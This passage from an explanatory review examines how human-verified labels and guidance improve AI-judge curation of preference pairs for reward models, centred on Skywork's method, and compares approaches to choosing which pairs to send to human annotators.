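The researchers ran two tests of human labelling, both on the first round only, because repeating all eight would have taken too long. In the first, having AI judges filter new pairs without human examples raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while having people filter them raised it by 2.3 points. In the second, showing the AI judges similar human-verified pairs led to a score 0.9 points higher than showing them none.

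In the second test, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. With the AI-written descriptions and guidelines, it rose by 1.1 points. With the full checking protocol, which includes search engines and leading language models, it rose by 3.2 points.

Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before any relabelling, so it is unclear whether the 0.4-point gain came from unaided human labels at all. The large gain came from people who could look up facts, have a language model run code, and ask several models for advice. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer3 could only search the web.

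These tests compare people who had search tools and strong models with AI judges that mostly had neither, so they don't show that people are better judges than AI models. A fairer test would give an AI judge the same tools and measure how much a person still adds. The researchers say they could not afford to use the newest reasoning models for large-scale labelling.

They also compared each labelling method with the labels in the gold data:

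| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The last method has an advantage because annotators made the gold labels with similar tools and guidelines. Still, people working without language models did much better than AI judges alone on subjective pairs, which is some evidence that human judgement itself contributes.

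A longer experiment ran all eight rounds without human-verified examples. Its average score reached 74.2, compared with 79.0 with human guidance. This is stronger evidence that human guidance helps than the one-round tests. The experiment seems to have reused reward models from the guided version, so human labels may have influenced it indirectly, and the true gap may be larger.

However, the researchers also combined all the AI judges from the project, including the newer ones, and tested them directly on the seven benchmarks. The combined judges averaged 86.0, slightly more than the 85.8 of the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. They did better than the reward model on tests of correctness but worse on most of the others. A reward model takes much less computation to run, which matters when it has to score millions of answers. Still, the result suggests a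 developer with newer judges might need fewer human labels.

Skywork's researchers designed the method, ran the tests and chose the comparisons, and no outside team seems to have repeated the eight rounds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the released 8-billion-parameter model on a new task, using 291 human comparisons about whether an assistant should draw on what it remembers about a user. The model picked the preferred answer 52.9% of the time, less than the 55.0% it would have scored by always picking the answer that used less memory. It chose the answer that used more memory in 81.1% of cases, compared with 45.0% for people.

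With 291 comparisons, the margin of error is about six points, so the model did no better than that simple rule. It had probably seen few pairs about memory, so this result doesn't contradict its benchmark scores. The result shows that even 26 million pairs can leave out a preference that matters to users, so a developer adding a new feature still needs to ask people about it.

The method also favours pairs with a clear answer, because annotators gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. They had to follow a guideline for each pair instead of giving their own preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. The method is likely to drop a pair like the gold and silver necklaces in the first section, or apply one standard to everyone.

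### Guiding the AI judge instead of pooling the labels

Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and AI data. In their mix, each human label affected only its own pair. The human and AI pairs also contained different kinds of answers, so the two sources may have taught the model conflicting things.

In Skywork's method, one human label can affect many pairs. It helps find the reward model's mistakes, serves as an example for the AI judges, and trains the gold model that filters the remaining pairs. If people verified about 100,000 gold pairs, the final dataset has about 260 pairs for each of them. A wrong gold label can also affect many pairs, which is a good reason to spend more on checking each gold label.

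The two studies also measured success differently. Banerjee and colleagues judged the answers of trained language models, whereas most of Skywork's results are reward model scores. As Lee and colleagues found, a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. But Skywork's researchers did train some language models. After reinforcement learning with the new reward model, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 with an older, larger reward model from the same team. This suggests that the improvement carries over to the trained language model, at least on those benchmarks.

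An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing two versions with the same pairs and the same number of human labels. One version would only add the human labels to the AI labels, and the other would also show them to the AI judge. If only the second improved the language model, the human labels probably helped by guiding the judge.

### Rival ways to choose pairs

Skywork's method looks for pairs like those its reward model gets wrong. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead recommends asking people about near-ties, where the reward model gives both answers almost the same score. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about the difference in scores is

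p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer. It is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.10 when one answer leads by two points, so a label on the tie is worth more than twice as much.

This seems to conflict with HelpSteer2-Preference, which excluded near-ties from training. But people can clearly prefer one of two responses that the reward model scores almost equally, and those pairs are the best ones to buy labels for. If people are also divided, another label mostly adds noise. A developer can't distinguish these cases from the reward model's score alone, but could buy two labels for each near-tie and pay for more only if the two differ.

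An AI judge's bias can also mislead a developer who uses its labels to decide what to ask people. If a judge favours long answers, a pair with one long and one short answer may look informative even though its AI label mostly reflects that bias. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the bias and people's preferences together, and choose comparisons that help separate the two. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges and 15 budgets. They also show that a poor model of the bias can make this approach worse than one that ignores the bias.

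*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) works out mathematically how a developer can divide a fixed budget between kinds of label with different prices. It treats human comparisons as a way to correct cheap but biased automatic labels, much as Skywork does in practice.

A method for selecting which pairs to label should at least beat random choice, but such methods don't always do so. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several ways of choosing which two answers to each prompt to label, using a language model instead of human annotators. Random choice raised a DPO-trained model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 points, while the selection rule from UltraFeedback raised it by 3.6. For reward models, UltraFeedback's rule did better, with a gain of 28.7 points compared with 27.8 for random choice. The best pairs to label may therefore depend on whether the developer is training a reward model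 or using DPO.
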